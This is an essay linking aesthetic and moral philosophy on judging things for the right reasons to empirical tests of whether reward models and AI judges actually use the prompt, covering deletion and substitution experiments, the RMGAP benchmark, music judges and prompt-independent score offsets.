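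Hume had considered a similar mechanism. *On Archibald Alison's Conception of Aesthetic Experience and Its Selected Sources* (Wawrzonkowski, 2021) quotes a passage in which Hume suggests that emotions pass easily between connected things, so that a reader's concern for Eve prepares him to feel for Adam. Hume cut the passage from the last edition he prepared. The poet made this connection by putting both characters in one story, and every reader can follow it. A reader who is moved because Eve reminds him of his sister has made a connection that the poem does not contain.

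Alison's follower Francis Jeffrey accepted a version of this distinction in 1811. He thought private associations give a person as genuine an experience of beauty as any others, but that people who make things for the public should rely on associations the public shares. This narrows the dispute with Kant a good deal. Alison may be right about how pleasure in a poem arises, but a critic advising other readers can still leave out memories they don't have.

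### Walton's categories

Kendall Walton's essay "Categories of Art" (1970) concerns facts about a work's origin. Walton calls a feature standard for a category if it helps to place works in that category, contra-standard if it tends to exclude them, and variable if it does neither. Flatness is standard for paintings, while the shapes on the surface are variable. People tend to discount standard features. Whiteness and the missing body are standard for busts, so a white marble bust doesn't look like a portrait of a very pale person cut off at the chest.

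Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints the best-known thought experiment from Walton's essay. A society has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs that all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but whose surfaces may be rolling, jagged or made of tilted planes. Its members would see Picasso's picture as a flat guernica, with the figures standard and the flatness variable. Walton suggests that the picture, which we find violent and dynamic, would strike them as cold or lifeless. The example illustrates what Cavedon-Taylor calls Walton's psychological thesis, that the aesthetic properties a work seems to have depend partly on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard for the viewer.

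Walton also thinks that we are right to see *Guernica* as violent and that they would be wrong to see it as lifeless. He says four things help to make a category the correct one for a work: the work has few features that are contra-standard for the category, it seems good when people see it in that category, the artist intended it for the category, and the artist's society recognised the category. A viewer can't see intentions or customs on the canvas, but on this view they help to determine whether the picture is violent or lifeless.

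On Walton's account, a picture is not better because Picasso painted it. Viewers learn from facts about its origin what to see the picture as, but they still have to look. *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton's later restatement, describes such properties in its subtitle as both context dependent and perceptual. The date of a poem can bear on its merit because "thee" and "thou" are ordinary in a love poem from 1600 but sound like pastiche in one from 2026. A reader can infer the date from Shakespeare's name, but once the reader knows the date and the genre, Walton's argument gives no reason to count his fame as well. A strict formalist would reject even the date, but would then have to say that a parody is as good as an earnest poem with the same words.

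### Liking a picture and being used to it

A picture can become more familiar without changing, so familiarity is a good candidate for an influence from outside the work. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which is called the mere exposure effect. They have found it even with nonsense words and polygons, and even when people don't remember the earlier encounters.

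Cutting (2003) tested whether how often people have seen a painting helps to explain their taste in Impressionist art. He chose 66 pairs of pictures. The two in each pair were by the same artist and similar in style, date and subject. To estimate how often people had come across each picture, he and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books in Cornell University's libraries. Then 166 undergraduates looked at each pair for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked better. They chose the more widely reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

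Students may have preferred the more reproduced pictures simply because publishers choose good pictures to reproduce. One piece of Cutting's evidence against this explanation came from 63 children aged six to nine, who had presumably seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. They weren't guessing, since the age groups agreed with one another and seemed to like bright colours, but their choices had no reliable relation to the adults' choices.

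The other evidence comes from a class in a different year, in which Cutting changed how often students saw the pictures. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, students saw the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the end, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same 51 pairs in the first study. Its share fell in 41 of the 50 pairs where the share changed. The two classes were two years apart and Cutting didn't assign students to them at random, but a difference between classes is unlikely to have shifted choices in the same direction for so many pairs.

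Cutting proposes that exposure, inside and outside the classroom, explains these results without any judgment of quality. But differences in how often books reproduced the pictures accounted for only about 30% of the variation in preference between pairs. When he showed 25 of the pairs to a group of academics and graduate students, their preferences correlated with the undergraduates' at 0.84. Exposure may explain part of this agreement, and the rest could come from the pictures' quality or from something as simple as their subjects.

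The children may also have chosen as they did because they had not yet had enough exposure. Hume thought that a first look at a work leaves a person confused, and that its merits and faults become clear only with practice and repeated viewing. If so, exposure may raise liking by helping people see what is in the work.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. If exposure raises liking directly, people should like bad pictures more after repeated viewing, but if it helps them see a picture properly, they should like bad pictures less. The researchers chose landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics".

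*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a paper sceptical of the result, reports that the researchers used 48 paintings by Kinkade and 12 by Millais, and that students rated how much they liked them on a ten-point scale.

| Painter | Students who saw each painting once | Students who saw paintings repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, counts the rise in liking for Millais as part of the evidence for quality. That rise was not statistically significant, so the case for quality depends on the fall in liking for Kinkade. The fall shows that exposure does not add the same amount of liking to every picture. Something about Kinkade's paintings made people like them less as they saw them more.

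It is harder to say whether that something was the Kinkade paintings' badness. The experiment compared only two painters, who differ in many ways besides quality, and it used four times as many paintings by Kinkade as by the other painter, so students may have grown tired of his style. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* objects that the researchers assumed which paintings were bad, and proposes using people's ratings at first sight to decide. Kinkade would be the better painter by that rule, because the students who saw each picture once preferred him. But the rule makes first impressions the standard of quality, and the dispute is partly about whether first impressions can be trusted.

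Meskin and colleagues offer a drop in liking after repeated exposure as a rough test of whether a painting is bad. They had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as a source of bad art for a follow-up, but dropped him because they liked his pictures more as they saw more of them. If researchers used this test to select bad paintings, it would be circular to then use those paintings to show that exposure lowers liking for bad paintings.

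The sceptical paper concludes that people can never be fully confident that their judgments respond to a work's own properties, because unconscious influences are always possible. This is a fair warning about introspection, since Cutting's students could hardly have noticed that two-second slides were affecting their taste. But Cutting did detect the influence from outside, and it shifted choices by about nine percentage points. An influence of that size could decide a choice between two similar Monets, but it would not make a person's whole taste arbitrary.

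### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction. In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth, meaning it earns him no moral credit. Honesty happens to be profitable in his trade, but profit isn't what makes it right.

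Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010), argue that a right act has moral worth when the person does it for the reasons that make it right, even if the person does not think of it as right. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. On her reading, Huck acts well because he has come to see Jim as a person, and helping Jim is right because he is a person.

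The main objection is that someone can respond to such a feature and still do right only by luck. In Barbara Herman's classic case from 1981, a kind man sees someone struggling at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and goes to help, unaware that the person is a thief. On most nights the same kindness would lead to a right act, but it doesn't depend on whether helping is right. Paulina Sliwa (2016) concludes that moral worth requires knowing that the act is right.

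Arpaly or Markovits can answer that the thief's need was never a sufficient reason to help him, so the kind man misread this situation but keeps the credit for the others. Markovits also denies that people must be reliable across situations. In her example, a man risks his life to save strangers, though he would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. She thinks this doesn't make the rescue less worthy. That seems right about credit for a single act, but someone choosing a lifeguard would want to know whether he would leave swimmers to save his dog.

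Choosing an essay grader is like choosing a lifeguard, because the grader has to work on essays that nobody has written yet. On Arpaly's view, it would not need a concept of a good essay as long as it rewarded accurate evidence for being accurate. Herman's case shows how this could still go wrong. A grader that rewards accuracy everywhere would mark down a satire whose false statements are the joke, so the standard has to include what kind of writing the task calls for.

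### Features that constitute value, features that are evidence of it, and the rest

A feature is relevant if having it is part of being good by the standard in use. A feature is evidence of value if it makes good qualities more likely without being one of them, such as an author's record of careful work. Many features are neither, such as whether an essay comes first or second in a pile.

We can classify a doubtful feature by imagining two essays that differ only in that feature. If the difference makes one essay better, the feature is part of the essay's value. If it doesn't, but someone who had read neither essay would reasonably expect the one with the feature to be better, the feature is evidence of value.

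The standard used to judge something determines which features make it good, but whether a feature is evidence of quality depends on the population being judged. For example, the longer answer usually wins in some preference datasets and loses in RewardBench, although the standard for a correct answer is the same.

Evidence loses its value as the grader learns more about the object itself. Suppose that an essay is good if its argument is sound and its facts are accurate, and that a grader has 200 essays, half of them by authors with a high reputation. Of the 100 essays by reputed authors, 80 have sound arguments and 72 of those also have accurate facts. Of the 100 by unknown authors, 50 have sound arguments and 30 of those have accurate facts. The chance that an essay is good then depends on what the grader has checked:

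| What the grader knows | Reputed author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Only the author's reputation | 72% | 30% |
| The argument is sound | 90% | 60% |
| The argument is sound and the facts are accurate | 100% | 100% |

Before reading, reputation makes a difference of 42 percentage points. After a check of the argument it still makes a difference of 30, because reputed authors are also more careful with facts. After both checks it makes none. Philosophers and statisticians say that the argument and the facts together screen off reputation from quality. With Q for quality, C for all the features that constitute it and R for reputation:

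P(Q | C, R) = P(Q | C)

The equation must hold if C is complete, because C then determines Q, so R adds no information about Q. A grader who has established C and still gives a higher mark because of the author's reputation is making a mistake, even if reputation generally predicts quality well.

### When a judge may rely on evidence

Real graders make errors even when they read every word. Suppose that essays by reputed authors deserve 70 marks on average and those by unknown authors 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A grader reads an essay and thinks it deserves 65. If the quality of essays and the grader's errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

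estimate = w × 65 + (1 − w) × group average, where w = 10² / (10² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the grader's errors. If e is 5, then w is 0.8, and the best estimate is 66 for a well-regarded author and 64 for an unknown one. If e is 10, the estimates are 67.5 and 62.5. Both estimates equal 65 only if the grader makes no errors. A small effect of the author's name can therefore be statistically justified, and it should shrink as the grader reads more accurately.

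Some judges have little choice but to rely on such evidence. An editor with 2,000 manuscripts can't read them all, and a patient can't inspect a surgeon's work in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes judge even beauty on authority, which relies indirectly on judgments that someone made from their own response. If every reader defers to reputation, no one makes those firsthand judgments. Cutting describes a loop of this kind in art, in which books and museums keep showing certain pictures, the public comes to like them, and their popularity rewards the books and museums for showing them.

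Evidence also becomes less reliable once people know that it affects the judgment. A long list of references suggests careful research until students learn that the grader counts references. A sound argument is harder to fake, because a convincing fake has to be more or less sound.

A student's mark is supposed to give credit for the essay being marked, but the weighted average lowers it because other students in the same group wrote worse essays. Better statistics would not remove this objection. Universities that hide names from examiners give up a little predictive accuracy to avoid it.

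An AI grader can read the whole essay, so lack of reading time doesn't justify relying on the author's name. But it may be unable to check a date or find a cited book. Experiments that swap the names on texts can measure how much a name changes the mark, but not whether the grader is using the name as evidence. One way to test this is to supply the missing sources. If the name affects the mark much less once the grader can check the facts, the grader was probably using it as a substitute for checking.

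### Four features of an essay

For example, the standard for a first-year history essay with a 1,500-word limit requires a clear answer to the question, a sound argument, and accurate evidence that a reader can trace.

| Feature | Constitutes value | Evidence of value | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Keeping to the limit | A 300-word essay has probably left something out | The word count, once the grader has assessed the content and the limit |
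| Citations | Sources that exist and support the claims | A full list of references that nobody has checked yet | The number of references, once the grader has checked them |
| Tone | Claims no stronger than the evidence allows | Confidence, from a writer who is usually right when confident | Forceful wording that leaves the claim unchanged |
| Author's name | Nothing under this standard | The author's record, if the grader can't check the facts | Fame, once the grader has assessed the essay |

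Length is hard to classify because it rarely changes alone. A new argument makes an essay longer and may make it better, and the grader should reward the argument. Repetition also makes an essay longer, and it should lower the mark if the grading standard includes concision. A tester who adds repeated sentences and expects the mark to stay the same has assumed that the standard doesn't include concision.

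Genuine and invented citations look alike on the page. If a grader can't look them up, replacing real references with false ones changes the essay's value without changing anything the grader can detect. An unchanged mark would then show that the grader lacked access to the sources, not that they were indifferent to truth. Some teachers also give credit for citing respected journals. Under the standard above, a journal's prestige is only evidence that its articles are accurate.

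Tone overlaps with content, because removing "may" from a sentence also makes its claim stronger. The grader should react if the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim. Whether formal register should count is more debatable. A teacher who wants students to learn academic prose can make it part of the standard, but one who wants to know how well they understand the French Revolution should ignore it.

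The author's name matters in more cases than the table suggests. If an essay on hospital reform includes the claim "I saw this on my ward", its credibility depends partly on whether the author was a nurse. If a student hands in an essay that someone else wrote, the writing is just as good, but a mark for the student's own work should be zero. In both cases the name provides a fact that is relevant under the standard being applied, much as a poet's name can indicate a date. A tester who wants to know whether fame alone changes the mark should therefore compare two names that differ in fame but not in those facts.

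## Removing or replacing what the judgment is about

Before testing whether a famous name changes an essay's mark, a tester can run a cruder test by removing the essay. If a grader gives 68 to a history essay and also to a blank page under the same title, nothing in the essay produced the mark, and there is little point in testing the effect of names or typefaces.

Language researchers have used this kind of test for years. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several research groups trained programs on the second sentence alone. On one widely used dataset, these programs got about two thirds of the answers right, compared with one third for guessing. The people who wrote the examples had left clues, such as the word "nobody" in many of the contradictions, so a program could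 do well without comparing the sentences.

### How to run the test

A tester scores the complete input, removes one part of it or puts something else in its place, and scores it again. When the object is an answer to a question, the tester can edit either part. Suppose that a reward model gives 2.1 to a good explanation of why the sky is blue. The other scores might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Score |
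|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | The explanation | 2.1 |
| (none) | The explanation | 1.9 |
| Please respond. | The explanation | 1.5 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | The explanation | −1.4 |
| Why is the sky blue? | Thank you for your question. | −2.0 |

The kettle row shows that the model takes the question into account, although a tester who saw only the first two rows might conclude that it doesn't. An explanation of how air scatters sunlight makes the question easy to guess, so deleting the question removes little information. Deletion tests whether the model needs the question, but the tester has to supply a wrong question to find out whether the model uses the one it is given.

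A large drop after a deletion would be ambiguous too. Reward models' training data seldom includes an answer without a question, so the score might change only because the input is unusual. Replacing the question with a filler such as "Please respond." keeps the usual format, but the filler isn't neutral, because an essay about the sky is a strange response to it.

The tester also has to decide whether to compare the candidates' scores or the gaps between them. Deleting the question might lower every score by the same amount, which would leave the gaps and the ranking unchanged. Tests that use reward gaps, such as one by Mao and colleagues (2025), can therefore disagree with tests that use the scores themselves.

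### Mathematics solutions without their questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that developers use to choose among solutions to mathematics problems. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. One model scores each solution as a whole. The other three score every step, and the researchers used the score of the last step.

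The problems came from five datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math. The researchers deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also shortened the solutions by removing the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

They first measured how far each edit moved the score in either direction, using 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question generally moved scores least, and leaving only the final answer moved them most. Among the edits to the question, new numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. They moved scores more than a completely different question did, but that comparison used only one reward model, the smaller of two Skywork models, with solutions from one small solver.

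Next, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of several solutions to each problem and counted how many of the chosen solutions were correct. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over four of the datasets.

| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Own question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
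| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the problem. Deleting the question lowered the score only from 66.5 to 66.1, but that is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection with the question had gained over no selection. For the Llama model that scores whole solutions, deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained. These losses are still modest, and some of the differences are too small to interpret. On MATH500, the smaller Skywork model did 0.6 points better without the question, which is three problems out of 500.

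The last column is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Replacing the question with a wrong one eliminated the whole benefit of selection for both Llama models and most of it for the larger Skywork model. The replacement would have had no effect if the scores depended only on the solution. These reward models therefore use the question when it is given, even though they can work without it.

### Why a solution may not need its question

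A solution often restates its problem. For example, a typical solution to "Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 5 of them. How many whole eggs does she have?" starts "Anna buys 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. She breaks 5, so 24 − 5 = 19 are left." Someone who had never seen the question could mark this solution with some confidence. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of the question their solutions repeated, so their deletions may have left most of the question in place.

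They deleted the question in one condition and the first half of the solution in another, but never both together. Deleting both could test this. If the opening steps make up for the missing question, deleting both should do more damage than the two separate deletions combined. If the reward model only checks that each step follows from the last, deleting the question should make no further difference once the opening steps are gone.

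The effect may also be small even when nothing restates the question, because all the solutions in a group came from a solver that had read it, so hardly any would answer a different one. Many of their mistakes are slips in arithmetic or algebra that a reader can spot without the question. The question helps only with a solution that misreads it, for example by giving Anna five boxes. It would be far more useful if the candidates included solutions to other problems.

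The effect of changing the numbers is also less damaging to the reward model than it may seem. If the question now says that Anna buys 7 boxes, a solution that uses 4 is wrong, and a competent grader should mark it down. A large change in score is what sensitivity requires. (The researchers reported only the size of the changes, so the scores of some solutions may have moved the wrong way.)

Changing the numbers in the question moved scores more than swapping in a question about train timetables, even though a solution about eggs is just as wrong for the timetable question as for one about 7 boxes. This detail favours their interpretation. The reward model may partly be checking whether the numbers in the question and the solution match, rather than whether the solution answers the question. The evidence comes from one small model, so the test would be worth repeating with larger ones.

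### Ordinary requests under the wrong prompt

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is mainly about using reward models to select training data, but it also reports a more thorough substitution test on everyday requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses under a series of replacement prompts. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness. Its validation set has 519 prompts with two responses each.

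They kept each response unchanged and replaced its prompt. Some replacements were other prompts from the dataset: four chosen at random, four of similar length, and the four closest to the original in wording or in meaning. A language model wrote the rest, which were three related requests that asked for something else and three paraphrases of the original.

The researchers report how far the score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores, and how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under every replacement. The latter would happen by chance 20% of the time with four replacements and 25% with three. The ranges below cover six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

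| Replacement for the prompt | Average fall in score | Own prompt scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Four prompts of similar length | 1.06 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Four prompts with the closest wording | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% |
| Four prompts with the closest meaning | 1.16 to 3.31 | 88% to 98% |
| Three related requests | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% |
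| Three paraphrases | 0.12 to 0.23, in either direction | Not applicable |

The Tulu 3 reward model had the lowest figures for random prompts, and its score fell by about 1.1 standard deviations whichever wrong prompt it received. In a separate test on an older dataset, HelpSteer, the researchers tried random prompts on 13 scorers, including three general language models acting as judges. Match rates ranged from 86% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99% for several reward models.

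Any of these scorers would pass a test of whether it ignores the prompt. But a scorer could get a high match rate just by noticing that a recipe doesn't answer a question about tax, so passing doesn't show that it accurately judges how well a response answers a prompt.

### What each control rules out

The paraphrases moved the score by at most 0.23 standard deviations on average, while the related requests lowered it by at least 1.08, so the fall isn't caused by just any change of wording. The prompts of similar length show that it doesn't come from replacing a long prompt with a short one either.

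The prompts with similar wording, and especially the related requests, test whether the scorer responds only to shared vocabulary. A response about bread shares many words with any request about bread. For five of the six models, the fall in score was clearly smaller with related requests than with random prompts. For ArmoRM, it was 1.90 with related requests and 3.65 with random prompts. This doesn't prove that the models rely on vocabulary, since a response about bread is also more useful to someone with a different question about bread than to someone with a question about tax. The match rates stayed at 94% or above, so overlap in topic can't account for the whole result.

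A further experiment with 170 to 199 prompts used replacements even closer to the original prompts. When the replacement was a larger question that included the original one, the response's own prompt won 90% to 95% of the time. When the replacement was only part of the original question, the rate fell to between 69% and 79%. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a response that answers a whole question also answers any part of it.

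The fixed-reply control tests whether some prompts receive higher scores whatever the response says, perhaps because they are easy or clearly written. If the original prompts had this advantage and the replacements didn't, responses would score higher under their own prompts even if the reward model never compared the response with the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." and scored this reply under the original and replacement prompts.

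Against random prompts, the original now won 19% to 21% of the time, which is chance. The design almost guarantees this, because each prompt in the dataset is the original for its own responses and may be a random replacement for others. The control is more informative for the related requests, since a language model wrote those and people wrote most of the originals. Five of the seven reward models in this comparison were at chance. For the other two, a Skywork model based on Llama and a Mistral model called DPA, the original prompt won 47% and 43% of the time, even though the reply fitted none of the prompts better than the others. Part of the fall for these two models therefore came from the prompts themselves.

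Chat models use special markers to show where a turn begins and ends, and leaving out the marker at the end of the response had a larger effect than any of this. The fall under random prompts shrank from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations for the URM model, and from 3.16 to 0.51 for the newer Skywork model. Leaving out the marker at the start made almost no difference. The end marker likely matters because reward models usually take their score from the last position in the text, where that marker always appeared in training. A tester who dropped it by accident would have concluded that a wrong prompt hardly affects these models' scores.

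### A missing prompt and a missing conversation

The same researchers also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, which is close to the deletion that Xu and colleagues tried on mathematics, but the outcome was quite different. With the real prompts, when people rated one of the four responses to a HelpSteer prompt a standard deviation higher than another, the reward models scored it 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With the fixed instruction, the difference ranged from −0.19 to 0.21, and three of the six models no longer scored better responses higher at all.

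This supports the idea that mathematics is a special case. A reader can infer much of a question from its worked solution, but cannot tell from a response to "Summarise this in two sentences" what "this" was or how many sentences the user wanted. However, the studies used different models and measures, and one gave the reward model no question while the other gave it an odd one. The choice of dataset also matters, since on HelpSteer2 the fixed instruction weakened the relation with human ratings but did not remove it.

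Deleting part of a conversation also changes scores. For 163 HelpSteer2 conversations with several turns, the researchers kept only the user's last message and the final response. Scores moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average across 17 scorers, several times as much as they did after a paraphrase. Some change is appropriate, because a last message such as "make it shorter" means little without the text it refers to. The average doesn't show how often the scores moved in the right direction.

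For two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report results only with the fixed instruction. They give no match rates for wrong prompts, so whether these judges can detect a wrong prompt remains untested here. They measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share went from 46% to 45% for Sonnet and from 50% to 54% for Haiku. The scores could still depend on the prompt, because the share can stay the same while individual scores change, as happened with several of the open reward models.

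The researchers also trained small reward models on the same preference data with different objectives. Two of them started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter network. The one given Bradley-Terry training agreed with human choices more often, 73% of the time against 69% for the one trained to predict the ratings directly. But it was less sensitive to the prompt. A random wrong prompt lowered its scores by 1.88 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for the other model.

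### When each response is best for a different prompt

Pairing a response with the wrong prompt tests whether a scorer can tell that the response was written for a different prompt. A harder task is to pick the one response that is the kind of answer the user wants when all the responses address the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark for this task, with 1,097 groups of four responses covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

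For each group, language models wrote four responses to the same request, deliberately varying their formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice. In one group, the responses define armed robbery. A short, formal one is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

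A scorer can't beat chance in this design by applying the same preference to every prompt. For example, a scorer that always ranks the four responses from longest to shortest has the right top choice for exactly one of the four prompts, so it picks the best response 25% of the time. When the right response is compared with each of the other three, the scorer gets three comparisons right if it ranks that response first, two if second, one if third and none if last. Each case occurs once across the four prompts, so it gets 6 of 12 comparisons right, or 50%. A scorer that always preferred clearer writing, or any other quality, would get the same result.

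Zhou and Li tested 24 systems. The best dedicated reward model among them, the newer Skywork model, got 70.0% of pairs right and picked the best of four 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model that ranked all four at once, scored 69.8% and 49.3%. Tulu 3 scored 62.7% and 39.3%.

These figures look low next to the match rates in *Poolwise*, where the same Skywork model scored a response highest under the prompt it was written for 97% of the time, even when the other prompts were related requests. *Poolwise* keeps the response fixed and varies only the prompt, so a preference for long or polished responses can't affect the comparison. In RMGAP, such a preference competes with the prompt every time. A model's scores may respond to a request for a short answer and still favor the long one. The requests in *Poolwise* also differ in content, while those in RMGAP differ mainly in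 the style requested.

Zhou and Li also checked whether each scorer ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%, although the two were almost equally accurate. Like other invariance figures, this one is useful only alongside accuracy.

Some of the reward models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and other language models judged whether they suited each other, with people checking a random 20% of the groups. A casual answer might suit a lawyer, for example, but still be labeled wrong. The reward models did worst on reasoning problems, where all four responses were correct and there was little room for differences in style. The result of 49% is clearly better than the 25% a scorer would get by ignoring the prompt, but it is less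 certain how far it falls below the best achievable score.

### Judges that rate music

When a response and its prompt are both text, they are hard to separate because each contains clues about the other. With music, a tester can remove the sound and leave the written prompt intact. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did this with five open models that accept both audio and text. The models rated 2,748 clips that 31 music generators had produced from written prompts. Fourteen music experts had already rated the clips for musical quality and for how well they matched their prompts.

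The judges' quality ratings had correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 with the experts' ratings when the judges had the audio, and 0.01 to 0.05 when they didn't. A judge without audio might still partly predict quality, since some prompts lead to better music than others. The researchers estimated how well the prompt alone could predict a clip's rating by using the experts' ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt. This gave a correlation of 0.08, which no judge exceeded without audio. With this control, testers don't treat every leftover correlation as a sign of a hidden shortcut.

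The researchers then replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. If a judge's rating depends on the audio, it should correlate with the experts' rating of the replacement. It can correlate with their rating of the original clip only through something the two clips share, such as the prompt. For match with the prompt, all five judges' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings of the replacement. For quality, only the ratings from Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni reliably did.

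Qwen3-Omni was the strongest of the five, but among clips from the same generator, its quality ratings depended much more on how well the experts thought a clip matched its prompt (0.37) than on how good they thought the music was (0.07). The exact split is uncertain because the experts' own two ratings have a correlation of 0.74. But when the researchers paired clips with wrong prompts, the model's quality ratings fell by 1.05 points on a five-point scale, although the music had not changed. A judge can depend heavily on a clip and still mostly rate something other than the quality it was asked about. Removing the audio would not have revealed this, because both kinds of rating need the audio.

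The other two tests changed how the researchers asked for a judgment. In one, the judges received two clips in a row and chose the better one, then chose again with the clips in the opposite order. Four of the five chose the same position both times in 69% to 99% of pairs, so their choice of clip depended on the order. Music Flamingo picked the second clip 99% of the time. The fifth judge, Qwen3-Omni, chose the same position both times in 25% of pairs and agreed with the experts in 67%, averaged over both orders.

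In the last test, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts' quality ratings ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings of the instruction. Wording also affected the deletion test. With the main instruction, every judge agreed more with the experts when it had the audio. But when the researchers repeated the test on 300 clips with two other instructions, for every judge at least one of those instructions left it unclear whether the audio helped with quality. A tester who deletes part of the input should therefore repeat the deletion under several instructions before concluding that an evaluator does or doesn't use it.

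## Separating the part of a score that depends on the prompt

The reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested gave responses lower scores when they were paired with the wrong prompts, so the models had evidently learned to use the prompt. Preference training doesn't require this, because a model can do well on its training data by comparing the responses alone. A model that does use the prompt may still rank responses in the same order whatever the prompt asks for.

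### How training can succeed without the prompt

Bradley-Terry training reduces its loss by widening the reward gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can widen this gap without using the prompt. A given pair of responses usually appears in the training set with only one prompt, so the model does not have to rank the same two responses differently for another prompt.

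Once a model has learned to count words, training also does less to teach it to check each response against the question. Training widens the gap between a pair's scores with a strength proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the preferred response. This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.047 at a gap of 3, so once word counting has produced a gap of 3, the training signal from that pair is less than a tenth as strong as it was at a gap of 0.

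The model needs the prompt only when the responses alone don't determine the label. For example, some users may want a two-line summary and others a full account, and the data may include short and long answers to both kinds of request. A scorer that ignores the prompt will get many of these pairs wrong. How much a model learns to use the prompt therefore depends partly on how often its training data contains such cases.

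### Adding a number to every score for a prompt

Preference training also leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. Let c be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to a reward model's scores, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B to prompt x:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

A number added to the score of every response to the same prompt cancels when those scores are compared. A developer could add 5 to every score for a question about the sky and subtract 2 from every score for a question about kettles without changing the model's training loss or its choice between any two responses to the same question. A scorer's numbers can therefore depend heavily on the prompt even when the prompt has no effect on which response scores higher. For example, a word counter that adds 100 points whenever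 the prompt ends in a question mark still scores the longer response higher every time.

Training a model to predict ratings directly does penalise such offsets. Suppose people rate two responses 3 and 1, and the model scores them 8 and 6. The gap of 2 is right, but both scores are too high, and a loss that compares scores with ratings penalises both 5-point errors.

Offsets matter when responses to different prompts are ranked together. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets evidently carried useful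 information about which prompts had good responses, even though three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, which don't determine the offsets.

### The prompt-free gap

A score can have three parts: one that depends only on the prompt, one that depends only on the response, and one that depends on how the two go together. The first part cancels in a reward gap. Mao and colleagues propose separating the other two by dividing the reward gap into a prompt-free gap and a prompt-related gap. The prompt-free gap measures which response the model scores higher, and by how much, when the prompt is unknown. The prompt-related gap is what specifying the prompt adds.

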